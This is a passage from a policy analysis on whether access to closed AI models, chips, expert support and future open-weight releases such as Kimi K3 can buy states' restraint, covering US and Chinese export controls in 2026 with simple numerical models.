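Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the government cited national security. A model's hacking ability could make access to it worth some restraint, but it also makes a government most likely to cut foreigners off. The most valuable access is therefore probably the least dependable, a difficulty that better drafting would not remove.

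Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected the order to push much of the world, at least on the margin, towards Chinese open weights. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, which quotes Khan, also reports that 35 countries signed an American declaration on AI that same week as part of Pax Silica, Washington's effort to build a bloc for AI and chip supply. Signing a declaration is easy, so it is little evidence of whether those countries would accept inspection, but they had evidently not given up on the United States. The Emirati official Omran Sharaf told Axios that it was too early to say how such orders would affect America's position.

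The objection is strongest for services that have to run every day. A hospital booking system built on a hosted model stops working when access ends. Hedlin adds that many users prefer open models because they are often cheaper and keep private data on their own machines. The objection is weaker for work with lasting results, since a flaw that a ministry has found and repaired with Mythos stays repaired after Washington withdraws the model. A careful government could run its daily services on open weights and use the frontier model for security work and research.

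Having an open model in reserve also makes a state less vulnerable to a cut-off. In the earlier example, losing access left the state 70 worse off when it had only old free models to fall back on, but 20 worse off when it had a good one. A state with a good open model can therefore accept an offer from a supplier it only half trusts, but it will give up less in return because access is worth less to it.

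A supplier could make its offer more credible by committing to a notice period, or by agreeing to end access only after a joint finding that a member has broken the rules. Either commitment would require the American government to give up some of the discretion it used in June. Even then, early access for defence would probably secure only fairly light restraint, such as security standards for data centres and prompt reports of serious incidents. A state seems unlikely to promise never to train its own frontier model in exchange, since it would then have nothing better than open weights to fall back on if the supplier withdrew access.

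## Chips and computing power as remaining leverage

A ministry that loses access to a closed model can fall back on Kimi K3 only if it has the hardware to run it. Unlike a copy of the weights, each chip has to be manufactured, and the manufacturer can refuse to sell it. Computing power is therefore the clearest candidate for something valuable that suppliers can still withhold. How much restraint suppliers could get in exchange depends on how much hardware an open-weight model needs and who else would supply that hardware.

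### The hardware Kimi K3 needs

To run a model at a useful speed, an operator loads its weights into the fast memory attached to accelerator chips. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes at four bits (half a byte) each. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 18 H100s.

The actual files are somewhat larger. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded K3 and measured 1,560.94 gigabytes, which needs 20 such chips. More than half of the difference comes from the number format. According to Moonshot AI's model card, K3 uses MXFP4, a standard in which every block of 32 four-bit numbers shares an extra eight-bit scaling factor. That averages 4.25 bits per parameter, or about 1,490 gigabytes in total. Moonshot probably stored some parts of the model at higher precision, which would account for the rest.

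The 104 billion parameters active at each step would fit on one H100, but the active set can change with every token. In nearly every layer, K3 activates 16 of 896 groups of weights, called experts, for each token. The next token may need a different 16, so the operator has to keep all the experts loaded.

The model also needs working memory for every conversation in progress. On 28 July Hyperstack got K3 running on 32 H100s, which have 2,560 gigabytes of memory between them and cost $64 an hour to rent, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the project that makes vLLM, a free program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. Each of these chips has 288 gigabytes, so one server can hold the whole model. Moonshot advises using 64 or more accelerators because, as Hyperstack explains, K3 runs more efficiently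 on a large group of chips with fast links between them.

| Set-up | Accelerators | Total memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at exactly four bits | 18 × 80 GB | 1,440 GB |
| Files as downloaded | 20 × 80 GB | 1,600 GB |
| vLLM's simplest recommendation | 8 × 288 GB | 2,304 GB |
| Hyperstack's test | 32 × 80 GB | 2,560 GB |

Most governments could probably afford to run one copy of K3, but serving a whole country is much harder. vLLM's reference set-up for Huawei chips handles at most 64 requests at a time. At that rate, a ministry with 500 employees waiting for answers at the same moment would need eight copies, and a tutoring service with 50,000 pupils online would need nearly 800. The set-up isn't tuned for heavy traffic, and a good engineer could probably make it handle several times as many requests, but the tutoring service would still need a large data centre.

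A much smaller model, with eight billion parameters at four bits each, takes up four gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop, so controls on data-centre chips don't affect anyone using it. InfoQ (2025) reported an intermediate case, in which the developer Awni Hannun ran an earlier Moonshot model, with a trillion parameters, on two Apple M3 Ultra desktop computers. It produced about 15 tokens a second and took nearly four minutes to give a 3,500-token answer, which might be fast enough for one patient user but not for a government office.

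### What chips are worth when the model is free

The earlier joining condition compared the value of AI inside and outside an agreement without separating models from chips. Suppose instead that

**value = 100 × model quality × computing power**

Quality is 1 for the best closed model. Computing power is 1 when the state has enough for everything it wants to do with AI. The two multiply because neither a model nor AI chips are useful without the other.

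Suppose a state has computing power of 0.3. A supplier offers chips that would raise it to 0.9, in return for restraint that the state counts as a loss of 40. While the best free models have a quality of 0.2, the chips would raise the value of AI to the state from 6 to 18. That gain of 12 is smaller than the loss, so the state declines. Then a developer publishes a free model with a quality of 0.7. The same chips would now raise the value from 21 to 63, a gain of 42, so the state accepts. With these figures, the state accepts once the quality of free models passes two-thirds.

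In the original example, a release like this led a state to stay out. The outcome differs here because the supplier is offering chips. The next table compares its offer with two others: the best closed model without extra computing power, and the chips and closed model together.

| Offer | Gain when free models have quality 0.2 | Gain when free models have quality 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model only | 24 | 9 |
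| Chips only | 12 | 42 |
| Both | 84 | 69 |

The release removes most of the value of the closed model offered alone and more than triples the value of the chips. The combined offer loses some value but remains well above the cost of 40. Hosted access is usually a combined offer, because the customer's requests run on the provider's chips. The original example's value of 70 for a good free model was for a state with enough chips to use that model fully, and few recipient states have them.

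A chip supplier can gain when a developer in another country releases an open-weight model. When the Chinese company Moonshot publishes a model, American chips become more useful to a ministry in Nairobi that wants to run it, and the US government gains bargaining power. Nvidia's public defence of open weights also makes commercial sense, because open models make its chips more useful.

Using more computing power can also improve the answers a model gives. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (2026) explains that K3's developers distinguish computing power used for training before release from computing power used afterwards for longer reasoning and longer tasks. Users can set K3's thinking effort to low, high or max, and Moonshot AI obtained all its published scores at max. A state that is short of chips and has to use a lower setting may get weaker performance than those scores suggest.

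The formula exaggerates the value of chips to a state with modest needs. For example, a clinic that has already translated all its leaflets gains nothing from a second server, however good the model is.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement. It follows Article III of the NPT, which makes safeguards a condition of nuclear supply. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless an international AI agency had found that the state met agreed safeguards. The agreement resembles O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, but its main reward for joining is permission to buy chips.

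The agreement could begin with very few members, because the most important companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield points out that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield expects producer states to join because they fear dangerous AI developed elsewhere and don't want their own rules undercut by a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven. Other states would then join to keep buying chips.

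Before a state could import chips in bulk, the agency would check that state's rules for companies that train frontier models. The rules would require those companies to notify the government before a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, protect the weights from theft and share the results of safety tests. Over time, the rules could also require risk assessments and government approval.

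The state would also track its chips. Belfield would start with a unique number for each chip and an international registry, then add chain-of-custody records and random audits. Later chips might have hardware that confirms their location or limits how many can work together.

In one proposed remote check, an auditor sends a cryptographic problem to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about its work. On-site inspections would come much later, if at all. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to produce its model inspection agreement.

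Members would withhold only the best data-centre chips and the most advanced equipment for making them. Belfield and colleagues estimated that such chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 chips overall, so phones and ordinary computers would be unaffected. A state that failed the checks could buy again once it complied.

Belfield argues that states cannot easily protect themselves by stockpiling chips, because new chips make older ones uncompetitive within years or even months. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying. Parties to an agreement could therefore keep penalizing a violator by denying it new chips, whereas they cannot withdraw weights that have already been published.

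The stockpiling argument is much weaker for a state that only wants to run free models. Hyperstack ran K3 on H100s, a chip that was almost four years old and not on the official list of suitable hardware. In the example, a state that bought its chips and was later expelled would still get 63 from them at first, and would lose out only gradually as newer models became too demanding for its hardware. If it had rented the extra chips in a foreign data centre, it would lose 42 immediately on expulsion. A supplier that wants leverage over such states should therefore rent chips to them rather than sell them, although states that remember the sudden loss of Fable in June will prefer to buy.

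Most of Belfield's conditions would be very little burden for these states, since they don't train frontier models. They would mainly have to keep track of chips and admit auditors. In exchange, the other members would get some assurance that nobody was using data centres in, say, Malaysia for a secret training run. Even a country with no frontier developers can offer this useful form of restraint.

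### Whether free models reduce the need for chips

Horowitz and Kahn expect states to have much less reason to stockpile export-controlled chips if open models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and core military functions such as intelligence and logistics.

This is right about chips for training, because a state that can download K3 has less reason to spend billions training something similar. But it still needs chips to run K3, and it has more reason to run K3 than it had to run the weaker models available before. Moonshot ran short of computing power within days of the launch. Li Xuanmin (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports a forecast by China Telecom's research institute that the number of tokens China uses each year will grow 350-fold, from 100 quadrillion in 2026 to more than 35 quintillion in 2030. A telecoms company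 has an interest in high forecasts, but free models have evidently not reduced demand for chips in China, which publishes most of them.

Smaller models are a more serious threat to chip leverage. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at each step. K3 has more than seven times as many parameters and more than four times as many active ones. At four bits each, K2-Horizon's weights would fit on three H100s. The model ranked first or second among the open models compared on most tests of coding and of multi-step tasks with software tools. It also beat at least one version of GPT-5.6 on two of the tool-use tests, though it did much worse on expert-level science.

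Suppose a smaller model of this kind has a quality of 0.6 and needs a third of the larger one's computing power. The state's existing chips then cover 0.9 of what it wants to do, so it gets 54 without anyone's help. More chips could raise that only to 60. A gain of 6 would hardly persuade a state to accept reporting requirements, let alone inspection. Releasing a smaller free model can therefore remove much of the leverage that came from the larger model's need for chips.

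This calculation assumes that what a state wants from AI won't change. Governments tend to find more uses for a technology as it becomes cheaper, and a ministry that has automated its letters may next want an agent working on every case file, which needs far more computing power. But the Ugandan developer who moved from Qwen to a smaller model had a narrow purpose, and the smaller model was enough for it, so chips already provide little leverage over users like that.

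Belfield's proposal also depends on a continued trend towards ever more computing power. Belfield concedes that the case for it would be much weaker if companies found far more efficient training methods or learned to train large models across many scattered sites.

### American export controls in 2026

The United States already decides who may buy many of the most advanced chips. It has used that power mainly against China, and this year it has both loosened and tightened its controls. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, changed how it handles licences for selling some chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption of refusal for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips, and introduced case-by-case review. These chips can run K3, and Nvidia's deployment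 guide includes a set-up with 32 of them.

In November the government tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips in foreign data centres even when they could not import them, and BIS (2026) presented its new rule as a way to stop this kind of circumvention. The rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

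The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A Chinese company could stay below it and still run more than 20 copies of K3 in Hyperstack's configuration, but it could not train a frontier model with that much computing power. Splitting the work between sites wouldn't help, because the rule counts the combined computing power of linked data centres that share resources. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

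Another part of the rule will affect many recipient states more directly. Morrison Foerster reports that it requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and cites the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting. Indonesia, a founding member of WAICO, can download any Chinese open model, but an Indonesian company now needs Washington's permission to get the best American chips to run one. A qualifying American cloud company building in Indonesia may not need that permission.

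That is a lot of power over Indonesia, but Washington is using it to keep chips away from China. The rule doesn't require Indonesia to adopt safety standards or report accidents. A bargain over AI restraint would need those additional conditions, and each demand to police Chinese customers leaves a state less willing to accept other conditions in exchange for chips. The January decision makes such a bargain even harder, because Indonesia's government might reasonably ask why it should accept inspection for chips that Washington is willing to consider selling to its own main rival.

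The rule could also change the value of American offers by slowing Chinese developers such as Moonshot. Suppose it lowered the quality of free models in the example, relative to the best closed ones, from 0.7 to 0.5. The gain from chips alone would fall from 42 to 30, no longer enough to secure restraint from a recipient that would lose 40 by accepting it. The gain from chips and a closed model together would rise from 69 to 75. Washington would therefore do better to offer the two together than to let recipients run Chinese models on American chips.

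### Huawei and smuggled chips

A state that cannot buy from Nvidia may be able to buy from Huawei. In vLLM's reference set-up, K3 runs on four Huawei Atlas 800 A3 servers with 64 processors in total. Each processor has 64 gigabytes of memory, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, so the four servers have about 4,100 gigabytes, well over twice what the weights need. A large Chinese model can therefore run without American chips, although the set-up gives little information about speed or cost.

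It is less certain that Huawei can supply the rest of the world, because China is short of chips itself. According to Li Xuanmin, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering estimated in September that China had 21 percent of the world's computing capacity and the United States 46 percent, and expected China's share to reach 30 percent by 2030. These figures cover computing capacity in general, so the shares for AI chips may differ.

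Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, estimates that China is six to 18 months behind the United States, and he too blames mainly a shortage of computing power, not of talent (Levi Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). He told investors that DeepSeek had only enough computing power for models of around ten billion parameters, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026). He presumably meant parameters active at each step, and K3 has about ten times as many. The same article reports that he predicted Huawei could end Chinese developers' dependence on Nvidia within a year.

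The remarks come from a leaked transcript (Feng 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), so Liang may have been franker than in a public speech. But he was speaking to investors, who would like to hear that money and better chips can solve DeepSeek's main problem. Even if he is right about Huawei, Chinese developers will probably take most of its output first.

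Smuggling is another way around the controls. In 2024 Belfield judged it relatively small, but Horowitz and Kahn took it more seriously a year later, and the November rule restricts five more countries because of diversion. Smuggling is a bigger problem for controls on running models than for controls on training them. Hyperstack's 32 chips came in four servers, which a smuggler could move easily. Belfield thought the largest training run of 2030 might need tens of millions of H100s or their equivalent, and nobody could hide a purchase on that scale.

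Both routes raise the computing power that a state can have without joining an agreement. In the example, with free models at a quality of 0.7, suppose that Huawei sells the state enough chips to raise its computing power to 0.6. The American offer of 0.9 then adds only 21, less than the 40 the state would lose by accepting restraint, so the state refuses. It would refuse as soon as it could reach about 0.33 by itself, which is barely more than the 0.3 it started with, so a few smuggled servers might be enough.

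The state would accept lighter conditions even with much more competition. If it lost only 15 from the restraint, as it might by registering chips and admitting an occasional auditor, it would accept until it could reach about 0.69 from other sources. Huawei would have to more than double the state's computing power before the state turned down the American offer.

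## Expertise, support and future releases as remaining leverage

A state with enough chips to run Kimi K3 still needs people who can build a working service on it, and within a year or two it will probably want a better model. If suppliers control either the skilled help or the better model, the third premise is wrong even for a state that can buy chips freely. A supplier can give skilled help to one customer and refuse it to another, but the next open release goes to everyone or to no one, so it would have to work differently as leverage.

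### The work a download leaves undone

Suppose a health ministry wants K3 to answer nurses' questions in Swahili. Its staff first have to adapt the model, either by training it further on examples of good answers or by connecting it to the ministry's treatment guidelines. They have to test it on real questions from nurses, since a high score on an English benchmark doesn't prove that its advice on malaria doses is right in Swahili. They also have to secure it by deciding which patient records it may read and stopping anyone from planting instructions in a document that make it reveal those records. After the launch, somebody has to update the software, look into wrong answers and repeat the tests whenever the ministry changes models. A company that hosts a model does much of this for its customers, but a ministry with its own copy has to do the work itself or hire someone.

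| Task | What anyone can get | What a supplier can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Free software and published methods | The developer's engineers and unpublished training recipes |
| Testing | Public benchmarks | Private tests, and knowledge of what the developer trained the model on |
| Security | General security tools and advice | Early warning of weaknesses the developer has found in the model |
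| Maintenance | Updates to free software | Guaranteed support, and improved versions of the model |

The middle column includes vLLM's free instructions for running K3, and a ministry that cannot follow them can hire a firm from India or Brazil that can. The developer's advantage comes mainly from what it left out of the release. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution in India, point out that a developer can hold back the parts that process images or sound, the software through which a model uses tools, and special recipes for the last stages of training. It could publish a model that reasons well but reserve whatever the model needs to act for paying customers. Outsiders can write substitutes for the tool software fairly quickly, but the training recipes are harder to reconstruct.

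Training courses are hard to bargain with because the supplier can't take back what engineers have learned. In the earlier example, a state short of engineers got 45 from AI outside an agreement and 90 inside it, so it accepted a loss of 40 from restraint. Suppose the supplier then keeps its promise and trains enough people for the state to use 90 percent of the free model's additional value instead of half. The value of staying outside rises to 65, so membership adds only 25. That is less than the 40 the state loses from restraint, so it leaves and the supplier loses its leverage.

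It could lend engineers instead of training local ones, since it can call its own people home. But recipient states have asked for capacity of their own, and a government that remembers June 2026 would see the purpose of such an arrangement. (Trained engineers also leave for better-paid jobs abroad, so the need for outside help may last longer than the example suggests.)

### Sharma's comparison with Ethiopia's telecoms network

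In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Chinmayi Sharma (2026), a law professor at Fordham University, argues that open-weight models can create lasting dependence on Chinese suppliers. She accepts that a government which downloads a free model controls that file for good, but using it requires chips, a cloud service, applications and trained staff, all of which Chinese companies sell. Each purchase makes the next Chinese product easier to add. A government that later wants to switch suppliers has to rebuild its adapted models on another base, rewrite software and retrain people, which can be expensive.

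Sharma thinks China has done this before with telephone networks. In 2006 ZTE, a state-controlled equipment maker, offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network, without the economic liberalisation that Western lenders would have required. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia awarded enormous contracts without competitive bidding, committed to more than a decade of repayments, and lost so much bargaining power that it later brought in Huawei as a second supplier.

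AI shows signs of the same pattern. Huawei opened a group of data centres in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model alongside them. It has also pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Together, that is ninety times the number of places President Xi promised in July, although Huawei's courses may be much shorter. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to bring developers to its paid cloud service, and Kotasthane and colleagues report that its cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the year to September 2025. Moonshot's revenue from selling access to its models has reportedly tripled since it released K3.

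The comparison is weaker for money and equipment. Ethiopia borrowed heavily and put up masts, whereas a ministry that downloads Qwen owes nobody anything. Sharma calls today's dependence "shallow", because a ministry can retrain on an American model within months, and adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes days. South-East Asia's best-known regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese bases, and the developer of Uganda's Sunflower moved from Qwen to Google's Gemma. By contrast, the United States hasn't finished removing Chinese equipment from its rural telephone networks after six years.

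Sharma expects real dependence only if adapted models, tools and trained engineers accumulate around Chinese models faster than countries can move them to other models. That could happen in a ministry with dozens of services, each with its own tests and staff who know only one company's software, but is less likely in one with a single chatbot.

### From paid dependence to restraint

Even deep dependence would not automatically produce restraint. ZTE got orders and favourable terms from Ethiopia, but Sharma describes no case in which China threatened the network to make Ethiopia accept a political or security condition. The wider power Sharma attributes to Huawei's success is over technical standards, including patents essential to 5G and a hearing for Chinese proposals at the International Telecommunication Union. This influence is useful to Beijing, but a country can adopt a Chinese data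 format without letting anyone inspect its data centres.

A government that wanted to use this dependence would have to make its companies turn away customers for reasons that have nothing to do with their business. Alibaba earns money when a ministry rents its servers, and it would lose some of those ministries if it demanded safety inspections. Beijing could order it to do so, as Washington ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable. The ministry could then look for another supplier. If the other supplier asks for no restraint, the most the first can demand is roughly

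**value of its service − value of the best rival service + cost of switching**

and never more than the value of its own service.

Suppose Chinese cloud services and support are worth 30 to a state, American ones are worth 25, and switching would cost 4, spread over the life of the agreement. China can then ask for restraint that the state counts as a loss of up to 9. If the state built on Chinese tools for years and its switching cost rose to 20, China could ask for up to 25. This increase is the strongest reason to take Sharma's argument seriously here. But a government that expects such demands later has good reason to keep its switching costs down now, as the South-East Asian developers seem to be doing.

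If both suppliers insisted on the same restraint, the limit would be the full 30, however easily the state could switch between them, because it could escape the conditions only by giving up both services. The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did this in 1992, when they all agreed to require full inspection before selling reactors. China and the United States are far from such an agreement on AI. In September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne, so their officials at least have somewhere to raise the idea.

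For now, competition between the United States and China weakens this leverage. Sharma urges the United States to offer good open American models together with affordable computing power and finance, on terms that a sovereign state could defend at home. Countries such as Ethiopia and Malaysia would welcome this, but it would give them a better alternative to Chinese services and so reduce the safety conditions that either the United States or China could ask for. US officials who want both to beat China in these markets and to secure restraint from customers will often have to choose between the two.

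A 2025 episode in Malaysia suggests which of the two Washington would choose. The Malaysian government announced a "sovereign" AI system that used DeepSeek's model and Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day amid American pressure. So outside pressure can change what a government does with an open model. But the American aim was to keep out a competitor's hardware, and nobody reported that Malaysia agreed to any safety rule.

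### China's move from promotion to selective control

In Sharma's view, a country depends most on the release it does not have yet. Until this summer, most observers assumed that Chinese releases would continue. In March, Luong (2026) wrote in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, that the country had gone "all in" on open models. In the paper's account, free models attracted users, who improved them, and the improvements attracted more users. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* was more cautious, saying that government support had played a substantial part in the success of Chinese open models but was not guaranteed to last.

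The companies had not always been open. Cheung and Wang cite Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai (also called Zhipu), who explained that the company kept its main model closed in 2024 and that management changed its mind after the success of DeepSeek's R1. Publishing a model made a company famous and helped with trust, since American customers would not accept an API from a Chinese company they could not check.

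In June 2026 Chinese officials began discussing limits with the developers behind closed doors. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the commerce ministry led the talks and that the state planning agency took part. Reuters revealed the talks on 7 July. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, connects them to Beijing's worry about the hacking abilities of Chinese developers' models. According to Kotasthane and colleagues, the Financial Times reported two weeks after the Reuters story that officials were asking whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese weights freely, and whether to limit the transfer of training data abroad. Officials also raised the possibility of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

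Chinese legal scholars had already worked out what a partial restriction might look like. At a round table that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property division held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed what Chinese writers call tiered governance:

- For basic and general-purpose open-source technology, developers would only have to file with the regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face real export controls and a security assessment.
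- Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. According to Cheung and Wang, the list would include any model whose published weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the criterion on computer flaws would have barred the release of GLM-5.3. By late July, a commentary account run by state television was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to the public.

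A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the most advanced weights poses little danger to China. Hardly anyone has enough computing power to threaten China with them, the engineer argued, and the United States, which does, has better models of its own. The argument is persuasive about a foreign government building a vast surveillance or military system, but less so about a criminal group that needs only a few servers to look for flaws.

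### The draft catalogue of 16 October

Under the October draft, the ministries would ban the export of 14 technologies and require export licences for another 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The draft's 23 AI entries include core technology for large models, AI agents, AI chip design, and the links that join chips into large computing clusters.

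The draft restricts a large model's core technology if the model took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. 荣 (2026) applied these thresholds to particular models in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, published in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The published versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek are exempt, while ERNIE, a closed model, is not.

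The ministries would also ban developers from exporting models of any size that they had trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and would require a licence to export those trained on "important data". They would ban exports of capable agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code. They would restrict, but not ban, exports of AI technology that helps people find software flaws.

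A foreign ministry's main concern is how it would receive the model. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) and Yicai Global describe quite different treatment depending on the route.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that the developer has already published | Outside the controls |
| A new open release | Automatic licence |
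| An API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

Chen's middle tier would have required a security assessment for frontier open releases. The draft instead licenses them on request, so the ministries adopted tiers but applied them leniently to open weights. Officials can readily refuse one customer and approve another only in the last row. Many governments would like the product that row covers, a closed Chinese model that is better than the published ones and runs on their own machines, where nobody else can switch it off. API access leaves the model with the developer, which is presumably why officials saw less need to control it.

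A commerce ministry spokesperson also promised members of China's new World AI Cooperation Organization additional help with technology exports for capacity-building, shared technology and joint rule-making, in an interview published by the state broadcaster (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). This is the closest Beijing has come to an access bargain. But the condition is membership, and the ministry has not asked members to accept inspection or limits on what they develop. It could add such conditions later, or the members could write them into the joint rules.

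The draft may have more to do with keeping companies Chinese than with bargaining. 荣 traces it partly to Manus, an AI agent company that its Chinese founders moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December for more than $2 billion, and Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. The interim rules therefore cover any change that puts Chinese AI technology under a foreign owner. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes the trade scholar Cui Fan, who thinks the catalogue can prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technology.

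### After the consultation closed

The public could comment until 15 November. As of early December, the ministries do not seem to have published a final catalogue. MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, set the interim system to last until the revised catalogue takes effect, so it continues. Before transferring a listed technology, an exporter has to register the recipient, country, purpose and approximate price. According to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, from the same state television account (玉渊谭天), companies now mainly want clearer instructions on how to apply the rules.

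Open releases have continued, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out during the consultation. A government that rushed to download everything in October would have done so before that release.

Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so. That seems right, since the licensing procedure would already be in place. Whether other governments should change their behaviour because of this possibility depends on what China would lose by cutting off the supply.

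### Why Chinese companies publish

Withholding future open releases would hurt the companies considerably. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, notes that many Chinese developers keep their models open to gain users. Kotasthane and colleagues add that free models push down the prices American companies can charge and bring business to Chinese clouds. In their view, Beijing also values the prestige. They conclude that China has enough reasons for openness that the policy could survive losing one or two of them.

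Kotasthane and colleagues expected Beijing to introduce restrictions gradually from late 2028. They describe three changes that would make restriction sensible. First, the industry would have to shrink to five to eight large companies that officials could coordinate. Developers had registered 820 language models by early 2026, but a handful now lead. Second, foreign customers would have to depend so heavily on Chinese cloud services that they would pay for closed models when the free ones stopped. Third, developers elsewhere would have to be pushing down American companies' prices already, so that further Chinese releases would lower them little further. The first change is under way, the second has barely begun, and the third has not happened.

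As the paper had predicted ten weeks earlier, the draft catalogue includes a capability threshold and a preference for members of a Chinese-led organisation. New open releases get automatic licences, so only the legal machinery for restriction has come two years early, not restriction itself.

The paper compares AI models with solar panels. China dominates the market for panels and has never restricted their export, because its companies earn money only when foreigners install them. The October draft, which the paper could not have taken into account, fits this comparison because it also lists 12 solar technologies. It controls the know-how and key equipment for making advanced cells, but not the panels themselves. A state that depends on finished products can probably count on the supply as long as selling them is profitable, but it may have more trouble learning to make them.

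These commercial reasons make the next release harder to use as leverage, because a recipient state has to believe that China would publish if the recipient complied and hold back if it didn't. They make a promise to keep publishing believable, but a state has no reason to accept inspection in return for something Moonshot was going to do anyway. They also make a threat to stop hard to believe, because Alibaba would lose cloud customers and Moonshot would lose some of its fame.

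The promise is also least dependable for the models that matter most. In March 2024 Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that a company with the leading model would very likely be irrational to publish it, but that companies behind it might publish theirs. Moonshot was behind when it published K3. By Yang's reasoning, it would have much less reason to publish its next model if it overtook Anthropic. American chip controls may therefore help to keep Chinese models open by keeping their makers behind. Kotasthane and colleagues see an opposite effect, in which the controls raise costs, drive out weaker companies and leave Beijing with fewer companies to coordinate.

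### How much a threat to stop would hurt

If Beijing made the threat anyway and other governments believed it, their loss would depend on how long they had to wait for a comparable open model from another country. Kotasthane and colleagues call this wait the compensation delay. In the earlier example, a good free model was worth 70 to a state, compared with 100 for the best models. Assume that without new releases its value falls by 2.5 a month, to 40 after a year, and returns to 70 when a replacement comes out.

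| Wait for a replacement | Loss by the end of the wait | Average loss during the wait | Total loss (point-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.5 | 3.75 | 11 |
| 6 months | 15 | 7.5 | 45 |
| 12 months | 30 | 15 | 180 |
| 18 months | 45 | 22.5 | 405 |

Doubling the wait makes the total loss four times as large, because the state waits longer and also falls further behind. Kotasthane and colleagues think a delay of 12 to 18 months would give China real bargaining power, especially over developing countries that had built on its models. In the example, a delay of that length would cause an average loss of 15 to 22.5. To avoid that loss, a state might agree to report serious AI accidents if the burden of reporting were 10, but it would not accept the restraint with a burden of 40.

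The wait for a replacement could be long, judging by what other developers now publish. Meta, Google and Nvidia still release open models, but according to Kotasthane and colleagues these trail the Chinese ones in coding and in work with software tools. Sharma thinks American labs treat open models as a side project. However, the main obstacle in America is that companies are unwilling to publish the weights of their closed models. Anthropic already had a closed model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro when Moonshot published it, and other American companies have closed models in the same range. Any of them could replace the missing Chinese release in a day by publishing weights. A Chinese attempt to use the next model as leverage might persuade the American government to encourage one of them to do so.

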